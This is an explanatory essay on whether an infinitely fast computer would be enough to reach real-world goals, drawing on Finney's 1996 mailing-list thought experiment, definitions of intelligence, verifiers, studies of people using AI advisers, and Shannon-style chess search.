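# Would unlimited computing speed be enough to achieve goals in the real world?

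## What the question asks, and what "unlimited" can mean

Whether unlimited computing speed would be enough to achieve goals in the real world is a question in the theory of artificial intelligence, and writers usually pose it as a thought experiment. An agent (a person, organisation or machine that pursues some end) acquires a computer with no practical limit on its speed, and nothing else about the agent's situation changes. Speed here means the number of elementary computing steps the machine performs per second, whatever program it runs. Some people think enough computation would let the agent find any program it lacks by brute-force search, which means trying every candidate and keeping the one that scores best on a test. Others think the hard part is devising the program or the test. Another doubt, which has little to do with programs, is that the agent may not know enough about the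 world or may have no way to act on it.

A researcher who wants to cure a disease and has a machine that finishes any program instantly still has to decide what program to run. She could list every possible molecule of up to fifty atoms. If a molecule of that size can cure the disease, it will be on the list, but she won't know which one it is among a vast number of useless and poisonous compounds. To find it she needs a verifier, a test of whether a candidate is right or how good it is. She might simulate each molecule's effects in a patient's body, but that requires measurements of the body that perhaps nobody has made, and a definition of "cured" that excludes drugs that eliminate the disease but kill the patient. Even if she does all this and finds a single formula, somebody must still make the compound, give it to patients and wait for the results.

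### Three readings of "unlimited"

Her prospects depend partly on what sort of machine she has, because "unlimited" can stand for three different assumptions.

"Unlimited" speed may mean speed that is enormous but finite. There are about 10^301 different programs exactly 1,000 bits long (the length of a 125-character text). A machine that tried 10^50 of them per second would need about 10^251 seconds to try them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. At any finite speed, then, the size of a search still matters, and a method that shrinks the search can help more than a faster machine.

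Unlimited finite computation removes that obstacle. Under this assumption, any computation with a finite number of steps finishes at once, with as much memory as it needs. In *Infinitely fast computer*, Finney (1996) asked readers of an internet mailing list about such a machine. It could be programmed in C or Lisp like any other computer, and every program that ever finishes would finish instantly. His practical interest was in machines "not infinitely fast, but still very very fast", which he expected from nanotechnology, so he hoped the answers would carry over to them. On this machine the researcher can run all 10^301 programs if she caps the number of steps each may take, since some of them loop forever. She can set the cap as high as she likes, but there is no general way to calculate a cap high enough for every program that would eventually finish.

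Arbital's *Hypercomputer*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI theory, defines a hypercomputer as an imaginary device that answers questions no finite computer could settle, however large. The standard example is the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. According to the entry, the physical universe is exceptionally unlikely to contain such a device, but theorists use the term to ask what would follow if they had one. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction, and AIXI, an ideal agent that builds on it, would both need a hypercomputer. A result about AIXI is therefore a result about a hypercomputer, and it need not hold for a machine that is merely instantaneous. It is easy to describe a hypercomputer by accident, because anyone who could run a program on Finney's instantaneous machine and see after one second whether it had stopped could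 solve the halting problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this objection in a message that Finney answered in *Re: Genius dogs* (1997).

All three are assumptions about calculation. None of them puts a blood sample on the researcher's bench.

### What an agent needs to reach a goal

Apart from a machine to compute on, an agent needs five things:

- a program, that is, an algorithm (a definite procedure that turns inputs into outputs) suited to the task;
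- a description of the goal, in a form that the program can use;
- observations of the world as it is;
- a way to predict the effects of actions, usually a world-model, meaning an internal description of the agent's surroundings;
- means of acting, in time for the action to matter.

The same list applies to a chess program, a weather service or a language model. For each item, one can ask whether more speed would supply it or whether it has to come from somewhere else.

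Some writers assume part of the list in advance, which affects how much their conclusions tell us about speed alone. Bostrom (1997), in a message headed *Re: Genius dogs*, imagined giving a person of normal intelligence an arbitrarily powerful computer "complete with camera eyes, microphones, robot arms etc.", so he assumed the equipment as well as the speed. Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, likewise gives every agent a body with adequate sensors and actuators, and makes the bodies identical so that he can compare the algorithms alone. The items on the list are not wholly independent, since an agent that already had a very good program and an internet connection might pay somebody to do its laboratory work.

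*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a game that isolates the need for observations. In each round, someone tosses two coins, and the player guesses the number of heads before they settle. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the player should always guess 1. Suppose instead that each coin lands heads with an unknown probability p. Two heads then have probability p², and exactly one head has probability 2p(1 − p), so guessing 2 is better once p exceeds 2/3. An infinitely fast player does this algebra instantly and a slow one takes a minute, but neither can reliably tell from three rounds whether p is 0.6 or 0.7. Both need to watch more tosses, and faster computing doesn't make those tosses happen any sooner.

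The description of the goal is easy to overlook because formal models tend to include it. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment sends the agent a reward in every cycle, a number that shows how good the agent's present situation is, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible. The medical researcher has no such signal until a patient gets better or worse. If she wants her program to compare a million drugs before anyone takes one, she has to write down what would count as a better outcome.

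Speed most plainly helps an agent act in time. *Computational Limits*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, distinguishes perfect rationality, in which an agent picks the best action regardless of the time and memory needed to find it, from bounded rationality, in which it picks the best action it can find with limited time and memory. In the textbook's worked example, an agent's plan improves as the agent computes, but delay steadily lowers the plan's value. The agent does best to stop after about 2.5 units of time, and after 4.3 units it would have done better to act on its first guess. Unlimited finite computation removes this trade-off because the best plan that the agent's program and information allow is ready immediately. Delays outside the computer remain, such as the months a clinical trial has to run.

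### Intelligence by results, and intelligence by thrift

Discussions of very fast machines soon turn to whether such a machine would be intelligent, or superintelligent, and the choice of definition can decide the matter before anyone has examined the machine. Legg and Hutter gathered definitions from psychologists, looked for what they had in common, and arrived at the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This defines intelligence by capability: what counts is the result. Their mathematical version gives an agent π the score

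Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes that environment. Simple environments count for more. One whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight.

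The weighting is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper on prediction and the choice of treatments when data are missing, endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects justifying the weights by Occam's razor (the preference for simple hypotheses). For the question of speed, it matters more that the formula has no term for computing steps. The formula represents an agent only as a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, and Legg and Hutter leave open how the agent arrives at that action. Agent and environment take turns, so an agent that performs a trillion steps before each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves with ten. Wasted turns, however, can reduce an agent's reward. The researcher with her instantaneous machine is in nearly the same position, because her computation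 takes no time but her experience is limited.

Bostrom also defines superintelligence by results. Wikipedia reports his definition as an intellect that performs far better than human beings "in virtually all domains of interest", a standard that the chess program Fritz does not meet. (He distinguishes several forms of superintelligence, including the speed and quality forms listed in the EA Forum's entry on the subject.) If medical research is a domain of interest, then a superintelligence is by definition far better at its intellectual side than any human researcher. The answer to "Could a superintelligence achieve its goals?" therefore almost follows from the definition, but whether speed alone would produce a superintelligence remains open.

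"Almost" needs some care, because even the best possible play does not always win. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, requires a superintelligence to be far better than all humans, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain, and points out that it still could not beat a competent person at tic-tac-toe, because optimal play by both sides ends in a draw. Legg and Hutter give an example in which the intelligent choice is fatal. A stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks of each one, "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note, and one who answers "No" loses it. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has settled on "Yes", without knowing that the stranger will shoot anyone who gives that answer to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say "No" and live. The intelligent choice is the one most likely to succeed given what the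 agent knows, and faster reasoning from the same twelve rounds would lead to the same answer.

Other definitions of intelligence take limited resources into account. Ray Kurzweil's, included in Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), is the ability to use limited resources, including time, optimally to achieve goals. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) cites Pei Wang's definition, the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Unlimited computation would remove part of Wang's condition, although knowledge could still be insufficient.

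Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, tried to quantify the same idea in *Optimization* (2008). He takes the fraction of all possible outcomes that the agent would rank at least as high as the one it reached, and expresses the rarity of that fraction in powers of two. An agent that hits a one-in-a-million target has exerted about 20 bits of optimisation power. He proposes measuring intelligence by dividing this power by the resources used, and calls the result efficient cross-domain optimisation, "cross-domain" because it has to work on many kinds of problem. A reader replied that if one ignores the resources, the "best" method is usually exhaustive search.

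If one molecule in 2^60 cures the disease, whoever finds it has exerted 60 bits of optimization, whether by understanding the disease or by testing every molecule in turn. A definition of intelligence based on efficiency would rate exhaustive search near the bottom. But someone who wants the cure, or who fears what a powerful machine might do, cares about the result. Yudkowsky himself makes this point about dangerous machines, arguing that a process that steers the world effectively is just as dangerous even if someone declines to call it intelligent. A definition based on capability therefore suits the question about speed better. Efficiency still matters for whatever remains scarce when computation is unlimited, such as experiments, materials and patients.

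### Sufficient conditions and binding constraints

A condition is necessary for a result if the result cannot occur without it, and sufficient if the result always follows from it. Oxygen is necessary for a fire but not sufficient. Whether speed would be enough is a question about sufficiency, and the answer depends on what we assume is already in place. Speed is sufficient for a researcher who has the right program, a sound test, good data and a working laboratory, and who lacks only computing time, but it is not sufficient for a researcher who has none of these things.

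The two terms appear together in a famous claim by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, which Raj quotes, that a physical symbol system (roughly, a machine that stores and manipulates symbols) "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Newell and Simon meant that such a machine *can* be intelligent if someone organises it in the right way, not that any big enough computer will be.

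In reply to Yudkowsky's proposal, the economist Robin Hanson argued that dividing by resources made little sense and suggested using a production function, which gives a system's output as a function of its inputs. One can then ask how much output rises when one input increases and the others stay fixed, which is more precise than asking whether that input is necessary or sufficient. Yudkowsky conceded in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) that his division was "handwaving", though he doubted that economists could do better for things like ideas and memories, which have no common unit.

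Hanson's suggestion leads to the idea of a binding constraint, the input whose increase would improve the result when more of the other inputs would not. Suppose the researcher's computer proposes C promising drugs a year and her laboratory can test L of them. The number she tests is the smaller of C and L. If C is a billion and L is a hundred, the laboratory is the binding constraint, because a computer a thousand times faster would not increase the number she tests, while a second laboratory would double it.

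The example is too rigid in one respect, because better calculation might improve the *choice* of the hundred drugs, so that one year's tests achieve what would otherwise take fifty. Much of the disagreement about speed concerns how far computation can replace experiment in this way. People who expect a great deal from speed think it can do so very far, while sceptics think it soon reaches a limit, because the calculations need facts that only experiments can supply.

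Raj's paper roughly estimates what happens when no substitution takes place. He argues that an agent can learn a set of goals efficiently only if it starts with suitable building blocks of information about its surroundings, and that it can acquire missing blocks only by evolutionary trial and error. He counts only the trials, not the computing steps. Suppose the smallest agent able to learn in 25 years what an average human learns in 25 years needs 400 million bits of starting information, evolution has to get 30 new bits right at each stage, and a billion agents can live and be tested at the same time. Starting from nothing, the process would take about 170 million years.

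Raj's estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. He states his principles as hypotheses and does not prove them, and the number of agent-years grows exponentially with the number of bits per stage. Using 20 bits instead of 30 reduces the total nearly 700-fold. He also leaves open whether infinite computing speed would overturn his thesis. It might, because the years in his estimate are time that agents spend living in a real environment while evolution selects those that can learn. An infinitely fast machine could run all of those lives at once if it had an accurate simulation of that environment, but otherwise the trials would have to take place outside the computer, in real time.

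## An infinitely fast computer in the hands of an ordinary programmer

On 11 October 1996, Hal Finney asked the Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in nanotechnology and other future technologies, to imagine that a genie had given them an infinitely fast computer with infinite memory. The task for "the typical programmer reading this" was to write a program that could pass the Turing test (converse in writing so well that a judge takes it for a human being) or, better still, one that was superintelligent. Finney asked where such a person would start, how long the code would take to write, what research it would require, and what sort of team could do the job if one person couldn't. His scenario involves an ordinary programmer, whereas discussions of powerful computers usually assume an expert.

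### Letting intelligence evolve

William Kitchen replied to Finney within four hours with an optimistic estimate. He thought the work would take weeks for someone like himself who programmed occasionally, days for a professional, and possibly hours for a first-class programmer. The programmer would write a group of simple programs that competed with one another and changed over time, leaving evolution to develop a mind rather than designing one. The programs could be clumsy and evolve inefficiently, since inefficiency would not slow down an infinitely fast computer. They only had to avoid getting permanently stuck at one level of development and avoid degenerating faster than they improved. If a population failed, the programmer would use the failure as a clue, alter the population and run it again.

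Most of the difficulty lies in meeting these two conditions. The programmer was already trying to find a population of programs that keeps improving until it is superintelligent, and Kitchen did not explain how to write one. Felix Ungman responded by announcing an Intelligence Programming Contest, with a prize of an infinitely fast personal computer to be delivered at the end of time. Anyone on the list could enter by submitting a program that would result in human intelligence or better.

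John K. Clark avoided this gap by choosing a process that has already produced intelligence once. He answered Finney by proposing to simulate the early Earth, from atoms up to oceans. Real computers can exactly simulate almost nothing larger than a hydrogen atom because quantum mechanics is too complex, but an infinitely fast computer would not have this limit. Nobody knows the exact conditions in which life began, so the programmer would simulate all the possibilities. Their number is enormous but finite, so the machine would finish in zero seconds. Clark thought that even a poor programmer with a C in quantum mechanics could keep changing the simulation until something in it started to evolve.

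For machines that are very fast but not infinitely fast, Clark (1997), in *Genius Dogs*, cited an estimate by Eric Drexler, a theorist of nanotechnology. Drexler had calculated that about 10^38 machine instructions would simulate every brain that existed between the Cambrian explosion, 570 million years ago, and the arrival of human beings. A nanotechnology computer the size of a large factory could execute them in about two years. Clark noted that the calculations were informal and unpublished, and that his readers were getting them third hand because he had learned of them through Carl Feynman.

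Finney saw an obvious flaw in it. He argued that brains become intelligent because their surroundings challenge them. Frogs need flies to catch, and apes need branches to jump between. A simulation would therefore also have to include bodies and a good part of the biosphere, which he guessed from volume alone would take 10,000 to 100,000 times more computation. Drexler's factory-sized computer would then need 20,000 to 200,000 years instead of two. Another member of the list, Hara Ra, doubted that evolution from the earliest microbes had taken fewer than 10^50 operations. Clark (1998), in *The Singularity*, answered by repeating Drexler's figure. At 10^50 operations, the same computer would need about two trillion years.

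Clark (1997), in a second message headed *Genius Dogs*, disputed how hard it would be to simulate the surroundings, arguing that the simulated world need not match the Earth on any particular day so long as it was logical and complex enough to be interesting. A weather model cannot predict next month's weather, but a meteorologist who saw only its output could not tell it from a record of real weather. Bostrom agreed that everything other than brains might be fairly easy to approximate, but noted that an approximate simulation would no longer be guaranteed to produce intelligence. He added that even a faithful simulation of one early Earth could easily produce nothing of interest, since there may be something like 10^18 habitable planets and, as far as anyone knows, intelligent life evolved on only one of them. He thought a multiplayer strategy game in which players could build things would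 be a better place to evolve intelligence.

Most of these objections concern the amount of computation required. They matter a great deal for any computer that somebody might build, but not for Finney's machine. Even Bostrom's point about luck no longer applies there, because a programmer who runs every possible starting condition also runs the lucky ones. He then has a different problem, which gets worse as the number of simulations grows.

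### Finding the clever creatures

Robin Hanson asked how the programmer would know which simulations to run and, if one did contain some very smart creatures, how he would find and harness them.

A year later, Finney had similar doubts himself. The few people who had replied seemed to expect success within days, but when he tried to think through a concrete plan, he found it hard to know what the first program should be. He used the example of Tierra, an artificial-life program by Thomas Ray in which small programs, or organisms, copy themselves, interact and compete for space. Smaller organisms normally have the advantage in reproducing, so the programmer might tell the machine to stop when the average organism had become very large, hoping that a large organism could spread only by doing something smart.

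Finney expected this to produce "a real mess", with vast numbers of programs living off one another in ways that would take years to understand. The mess might contain human-level minds talking to each other in fragments of code, but the programmer could not see where one object ended and another began. Or Tierra's world might be too simple or too chaotic for intelligence to evolve. Leevi Marttila was far more hopeful. He thought a beginner's programming errors would spread through the computer and evolve into a superintelligence, whatever the beginner had meant to write. Neither had evidence from a run nearly long enough to settle the question.

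Size is a poor test for intelligence, and in Finney's example a programmer who relies on such a test ends up with a full computer and no usable result. Stephen de Vries had no doubt that the project would succeed, but he wanted the evolving programs to receive a lot of sensible input and regular feedback from the real world. Otherwise, he thought, people would not understand the output.

The programmer would also have to get the creatures to work on his problems. Finney joked that simulated minds would get no further than human level, because on reaching it they would stop improving and build their own simulations to evolve something smarter, and that the minds in those simulations would do the same. The joke reflects a serious problem, because creatures that evolved by surviving in their own world would have no particular reason to help him. He would have to find a way to communicate with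 them and something to offer them.

### What a week's teaching would have to include

Bostrom's hypothesis of October 1997 allows the programmer some help. The person of normal intelligence to whom Bostrom gave a powerful computer and robot arms also knows the basics of a programming language. According to the hypothesis, less than a week's teaching could enable him to program the computer to achieve superintelligence. (The discussion had begun with Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, and its half-serious scheme for training poodles to carry out the steps of a computation.)

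His reason was that a "universal intelligence algorithm" might be very simple. Some genetic algorithm (a method that breeds new candidates from the best of the last batch) or some learning rule for a neural network might fit on the back of an envelope and achieve superintelligence, given enough hardware. A smart person might discover it in a few months, or perhaps in an afternoon. Bostrom suggested that nobody had done so because researchers had no practical reason to look for an algorithm that would be hopelessly inefficient on real computers.

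The hypothesis is less about ordinary people than it first seems, because it depends on whether a short algorithm exists and whether the teacher already knows it. Almost anyone can learn to type in an algorithm that fits on an envelope, but no teacher can help if the algorithm runs to a million lines that nobody has written.

Damien Sullivan thought everyone already knew the algorithm, which he summarised as trying a bunch of things, seeing what happens, picking what worked best and repeating. He added that the tricks lay in how to represent ideas and how to select among them. On selection, Bostrom replied that with a numerical measure of success, the programmer could improve his candidates step by step, or in principle search through all of them. But checking each candidate by hand would take far too long, so the week's lessons would have to teach him to write a program that judges whether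 another program is intelligent. Bostrom did not know how to formalise that. A fixed IQ test would fail, because evolution would produce a network that could answer only those questions.

Bostrom's hypothesis also relies on "unlimited interaction with the external world", which a fast computer does not provide. If it takes one minute to test a candidate program on the robot arms, one set of arms can test about 525,600 candidates in a year. More arms would increase that number, but the speed of the arms would still limit how quickly each test could run.

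### Every program of up to 1,000 bits

Suppose the programmer gives up on evolution and simply tries every short program. This would show how much depends on the test. Before he starts, though, he has to deal with an objection to the machine itself.

Bostrom argued that the machine would solve the halting problem. In his proof sketch, an ordinary PC gives the fast machine a program and checks after one second whether it has replied "Halted". This would make the genie's gift a hypercomputer, but Bostrom doubted that Finney's description was logically consistent. If the fast machine were simulating the PC, a possibility Bostrom mentioned in passing, there would be a contradiction, because someone could write a program that finds out whether it will stop and then does the opposite. Finney replied that no such computer exists anyway, and that he wanted to know how hard it would be, logically,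 to come up with a method for creating intelligence.

A step limit avoids the trouble, because every run then ends. Suppose the programmer sets it at 10^400 steps for each program.

There are 2^1001 − 2 strings of between 1 and 1,000 bits, or about 2 × 10^301. In an afternoon, a typical programmer could write code that counts through the strings, runs each one as a program up to the limit and stores whatever it prints. The machine would finish immediately. If Bostrom's envelope algorithm fits into 1,000 bits and produces its output within the limit, that output is now in storage. If it needs 8,000 bits, the programmer can change one number and run the search again.

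The programmer now has about 10^301 outputs to choose from. If he looked at one every second for eighty years without sleeping, he would get through about 2.5 billion. An automatic test would therefore have to reject all but about one in 10^292 before he looked at any.

Suppose he uses an IQ test of 60 questions with eight possible answers each. Picking one answer out of eight takes three bits, so the whole answer key takes 180 bits. If the instruction to print it takes another 100 bits, a 1,000-bit program has 720 bits left over. If the computer ignores those bits, they can be filled in 2^720 ways, or about 5 × 10^216, so at least that many programs get full marks by printing a stored list of answers. Choosing the shortest program with full marks doesn't help either, since a program that can reason may well be longer than 280 bits.

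A longer test is better. The key to 10,000 such questions takes 30,000 bits, and if the answers had no pattern, no 1,000-bit program could contain them. A program that short with full marks must therefore use some regularity in the answers. The regularity might be the reasoning that the questions call for, or a habit of whoever wrote them. If the programmer generates the questions with a short program, the search may return a copy of that program, which produces the right answers without any wider ability. He therefore needs many varied problems with reliable answers, and somebody has to write and check them. This is hard work, but much less than designing a mind by hand, which supports the optimists' view.

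### Goals that come with a test

For many goals other than intelligence, the test is easy to write. In a 2020 version of Finney's story, the machine is a small black laptop. Its owner types in a program and any finite speed, and the result appears after one minute. The writer had planned to continue the story but could think of few interesting uses for the laptop that weren't already possible, so he or she asked readers for ideas. Readers suggested many, and these differ greatly in how far the owner could check the results.

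| Suggested use | How the owner could check an answer | What the check needs from outside the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Mine bitcoin | See whether the number found satisfies the currency's published rule | The current record of transactions |
| Decrypt secret data | See whether the decrypted file makes sense | A copy of the file |
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | Check that each line follows from the axioms and earlier lines | Nothing |
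| Find the best program for a machine-learning challenge | Score the program on new examples | Examples with known answers |
| Work out what human genes do | Compare a simulated body with real ones | Detailed measurements of bodies |
| Cure cancer | See whether a simulated patient recovers unharmed | An accurate model of the patient and a definition of "unharmed" |

Finding a proof is the clearest example of a task that unlimited speed makes possible. A reader proposed trying every text shorter than about 100 terabytes, and a proof-checking program could reject all the wrong ones without any knowledge of the world. If none passed, the owner would learn that no proof that short existed in the system he had chosen, though a longer one might. Trying every key usually works for decryption too, but it fails when the key is random, secret, used only once and as long as the message. The search then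 produces every possible message of that length, and nothing in the file indicates which one the sender wrote.

A programmer can generally write a complete verifier when success depends only on numbers, symbols or fixed rules. When success is an event in the world, such as a patient's recovery, the verifier needs either the event itself or a model accurate enough to replace it. The 2020 story's writer similarly doubted that calculating how the human body works would be simple, at least at first.

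Achieving the easy goals can help with the hard ones, which is a good argument for speed. An owner who mined a few hundred million dollars' worth of bitcoin, as one reader suggested, could hire biologists, rent laboratories and pay people to write test questions, and so get the skills and measurements that the machine could not compute. But he can buy these only because other people have them and are willing to sell, and the coins keep their value only while buyers believe that nobody owns such a machine. The story's writer had a similar worry, and planned to be careful at first so that nobody powerful would notice the laptop and take it away.

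### Ordinary people with powerful tools

Nobody has tested Finney's programmer, but researchers have given ordinary people access to language models, which produce plausible answers faster than their users can judge them. This is only an analogy, because a language model is finite and skilled people have already programmed and trained it. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether a beginner could write such a program. They are relevant to the later step, when a person with no special training has to recognise a good answer and act on it.

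One such task is medical self-triage, in which a person with symptoms decides whether to seek emergency care, see a doctor or stay at home. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, a randomised trial, members of the public judged cases before and after consulting either ChatGPT or Ada, an app designed to assess symptoms. Their accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but hardly changed with ChatGPT, going from 54.8% to 54.2%. ChatGPT users became worse at recognising cases that needed no doctor, with accuracy on those cases falling from 16.3% to 8.1%.

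*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* reviews studies in which language models alone averaged between 57.8% and 70.0% accuracy and laypeople alone between 47.3% and 62.4%. The people who had ChatGPT's help therefore scored about as well as people usually do without it, and below the range for models alone, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different cases. The trial's figures for Ada show more directly that people often don't take good advice. Participants who started with a wrong answer switched to Ada's correct one in only 63 of 170 cases. Their caution was sometimes useful, because they also kept a correct answer in 21 of the 29 cases in which Ada's advice was wrong.

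Running a business is closer to the open-ended goals in Finney's question, because there is no answer key. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya in 2023. They randomly assigned half to receive a WhatsApp adviser that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and half to receive business-training guides. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it than similar owners without it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The difference in effect between weaker and stronger owners is better established than the stronger owners' gain.

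*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice but used it differently. Weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, cutting prices and spending more on advertising, which shrank their margins or raised their costs. Stronger owners picked out ideas that suited their own business. One, who ran a car wash, began selling cold drinks to waiting customers. The adviser could list the options, but the owners had to verify which were good, and some were much better at this than others. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that human coaches might help close the gap, and cited some evidence for this.

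Researchers have also registered *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, a trial in which half of a group of entrepreneurs in Kampala receive a customised language model. They plan to compare the two halves through follow-up surveys. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) tested the effect of teaching on 515 fast-growing startups. All of them received access to leading AI models and technical training, according to Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice. The firms that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the others, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. The largest gains went to firms at or above the 90th percentile, so the average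 is a poor guide to how much a typical startup gained.

This result gives Bostrom's hypothesis some support, since a little instruction made a large difference to people who already had the same tools. But the instructors taught methods that had already worked at other companies, whereas in 1997 nobody had a working superintelligent program to show Bostrom's student.

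## Chess: where speed would be enough in principle

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay about a chess-playing automaton that Johann Maelzel was exhibiting in the United States. Poe thought, correctly, that a person was hidden inside it. One of his reasons, in a passage that History of Information reprints, was that no mechanism could play chess. He argued that wheels and gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows from the last, but "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other".

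It is true that a chess position does not dictate the next move. A fixed procedure can still choose one, however, if it works through every reply the opponent could make. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described such a procedure. He also rejected Poe's argument that the automaton could not be a machine because it sometimes lost. A machine that always wins, Shannon pointed out, is much harder to design than one that wins occasionally. (The two texts are now a standard illustration of the claim, made in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *MIRI’s Approach*, that a solution for unlimited computers has to come before a practical one.)

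### Searching to the end of the game

Shannon's procedure works on a game tree, which starts from the current position and branches for every legal move, then for every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play ends in a win, a draw or a loss. The program then works backwards from the endings.

Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and the game then ends. The table gives the nine results, with +1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win.

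| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Black will choose the lowest number in whichever row White picks, so each move is worth the minimum of its row. White should play A, which has the highest minimum and leads to a draw. Move B wins against two of the three replies, but a competent opponent will play the third.

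The same rule covers the whole of chess. If V(P) is the value of a position P, then

- V(P) is the result, when the game is over at P;
- V(P) is the largest value among the positions one move away, when White is to move;
- V(P) is the smallest value among those positions, when Black is to move.

This takes a few lines of code, plus the rules of the game. Shannon's outline of a chess program has ten routines, and eight of them only make moves or list the legal ones. The search must end, because a game is drawn after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon gives 6,350 moves as the longest possible game. The search also needs little memory, since the program can explore one line at a time. Using Shannon's figures of about 360 bits for a list of moves and 256 for a position, the longest line would fit into about a megabyte.

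With unlimited but finite computation, then, an ordinary programmer could write a perfect chess player in an afternoon or two. Shannon imagined two players with unlimited intellects. After they drew colours and looked at the pieces, one would either resign or offer a draw, which the other would accept. Nobody knows which would happen. Shannon suspected a draw, partly because 25 of the 34 games in the world championship match between Capablanca and Alekhine had ended that way. If he was right, perfect play cannot guarantee a win in chess, just as it cannot in tic-tac-toe.

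### What a thousandfold speed-up buys

Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives 10^120. He wrote that a machine examining one line of play every microsecond would need "over 10^90 years" to choose its first move, though his own figures give about 3 × 10^106 years. *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, a set of lecture notes (Hsu, 2025), estimates that present machines are about 10^8 times faster. At that speed, the search would still take more than 10^98 years.

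Many lines of play lead to the same position, and Shannon estimated that there are only about 10^43 possible positions. A program that stored the value of each position would have to evaluate it only once, but it would need an impossible amount of memory. At 200 million positions per second, it would also need about 10^27 years.

The game tree grows exponentially with search depth. Each position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one half-move further ahead (one move by one player) takes about 35 times as much work. Since 35 × 35 is 1,225, a machine a thousand times faster can search slightly less than two half-moves deeper in the same time.

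Alpha-beta pruning roughly doubles this gain by skipping branches that cannot affect the choice of move. In the small tree above, suppose the program has examined all three replies to A and found that A guarantees a draw. The first reply to B leads to a win for Black, so B is worse than A whatever the other replies lead to, and the program skips them. The first reply to C leads to a draw, so C cannot be better than A, and the program skips the other replies to C too. It has examined five results instead of nine and still chosen the right move. In a deeper tree, the program keeps track of two numbers: alpha, the result White can already guarantee, and beta, the result Black can already limit White to. It abandons a branch as soon as alpha is at least as large as beta.

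The saving depends on the order of the search. If the program had left A until last and come to Black's best reply last in every row, it would have examined all nine results. With ideal ordering, a search d half-moves deep examines about 2 × 35^(d/2) final positions instead of 35^d. Each extra half-move multiplies the work by about 5.9, the square root of 35, so a thousandfold speed-up adds nearly four half-moves. Real programs seem to come close to this. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, cites an estimate by David Levy and Monroe Newborn that a chess program needs six times the speed to search one half-move deeper.

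Even ideal pruning leaves about 10^62 positions to search in a game of 80 half-moves. No computer that anyone could build would finish that search, so a practical program has to stop early and judge unfinished games.

### Judging an unfinished game

Shannon judged positions with an evaluation function, a formula that gives any position a score. His example counted 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, took off half a point for each weak pawn, and added a tenth of a point for each available move. The program searches as far as it can, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards as before. The result is only as good as the formula, and Shannon called his coefficients a rough estimate.

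Shannon expected a simple chess program to be slow and weak. It would be slow because looking three moves ahead for each side meant about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at one microsecond each. It would play weakly because it could stop searching in the middle of an exchange, such as just after White's queen had captured Black's, and count White as a queen ahead although Black was about to recapture. Shannon therefore proposed following captures and checks until the position settled, and ignoring moves that looked pointless. He cited an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master considered just 44 positions before choosing a move.

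Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, relied on far more calculation than that. In 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, under standard tournament time controls, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. By the figures in Coding Horror's *Chess*, it could examine 200 million positions per second, twice as many as the year before. In three minutes it could examine 36 billion, enough to look about seven half-moves ahead without pruning and about thirteen with ideal pruning. Speed let Deep Blue look further ahead, but it still relied on human judgement to evaluate the position at the end of every line. IBM's engineers had put a great deal of chess knowledge into its evaluation function, with advice from grandmasters.

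Later programs learned that judgement for themselves. Shannon had considered a program that would adjust its coefficients based on the results of its games, but he thought the known methods were impractical. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, did something similar on a much larger scale by training a neural network on games against itself. Stockfish, a leading free chess program, has used a neural network in its evaluation by default since version 12, released in 2020.

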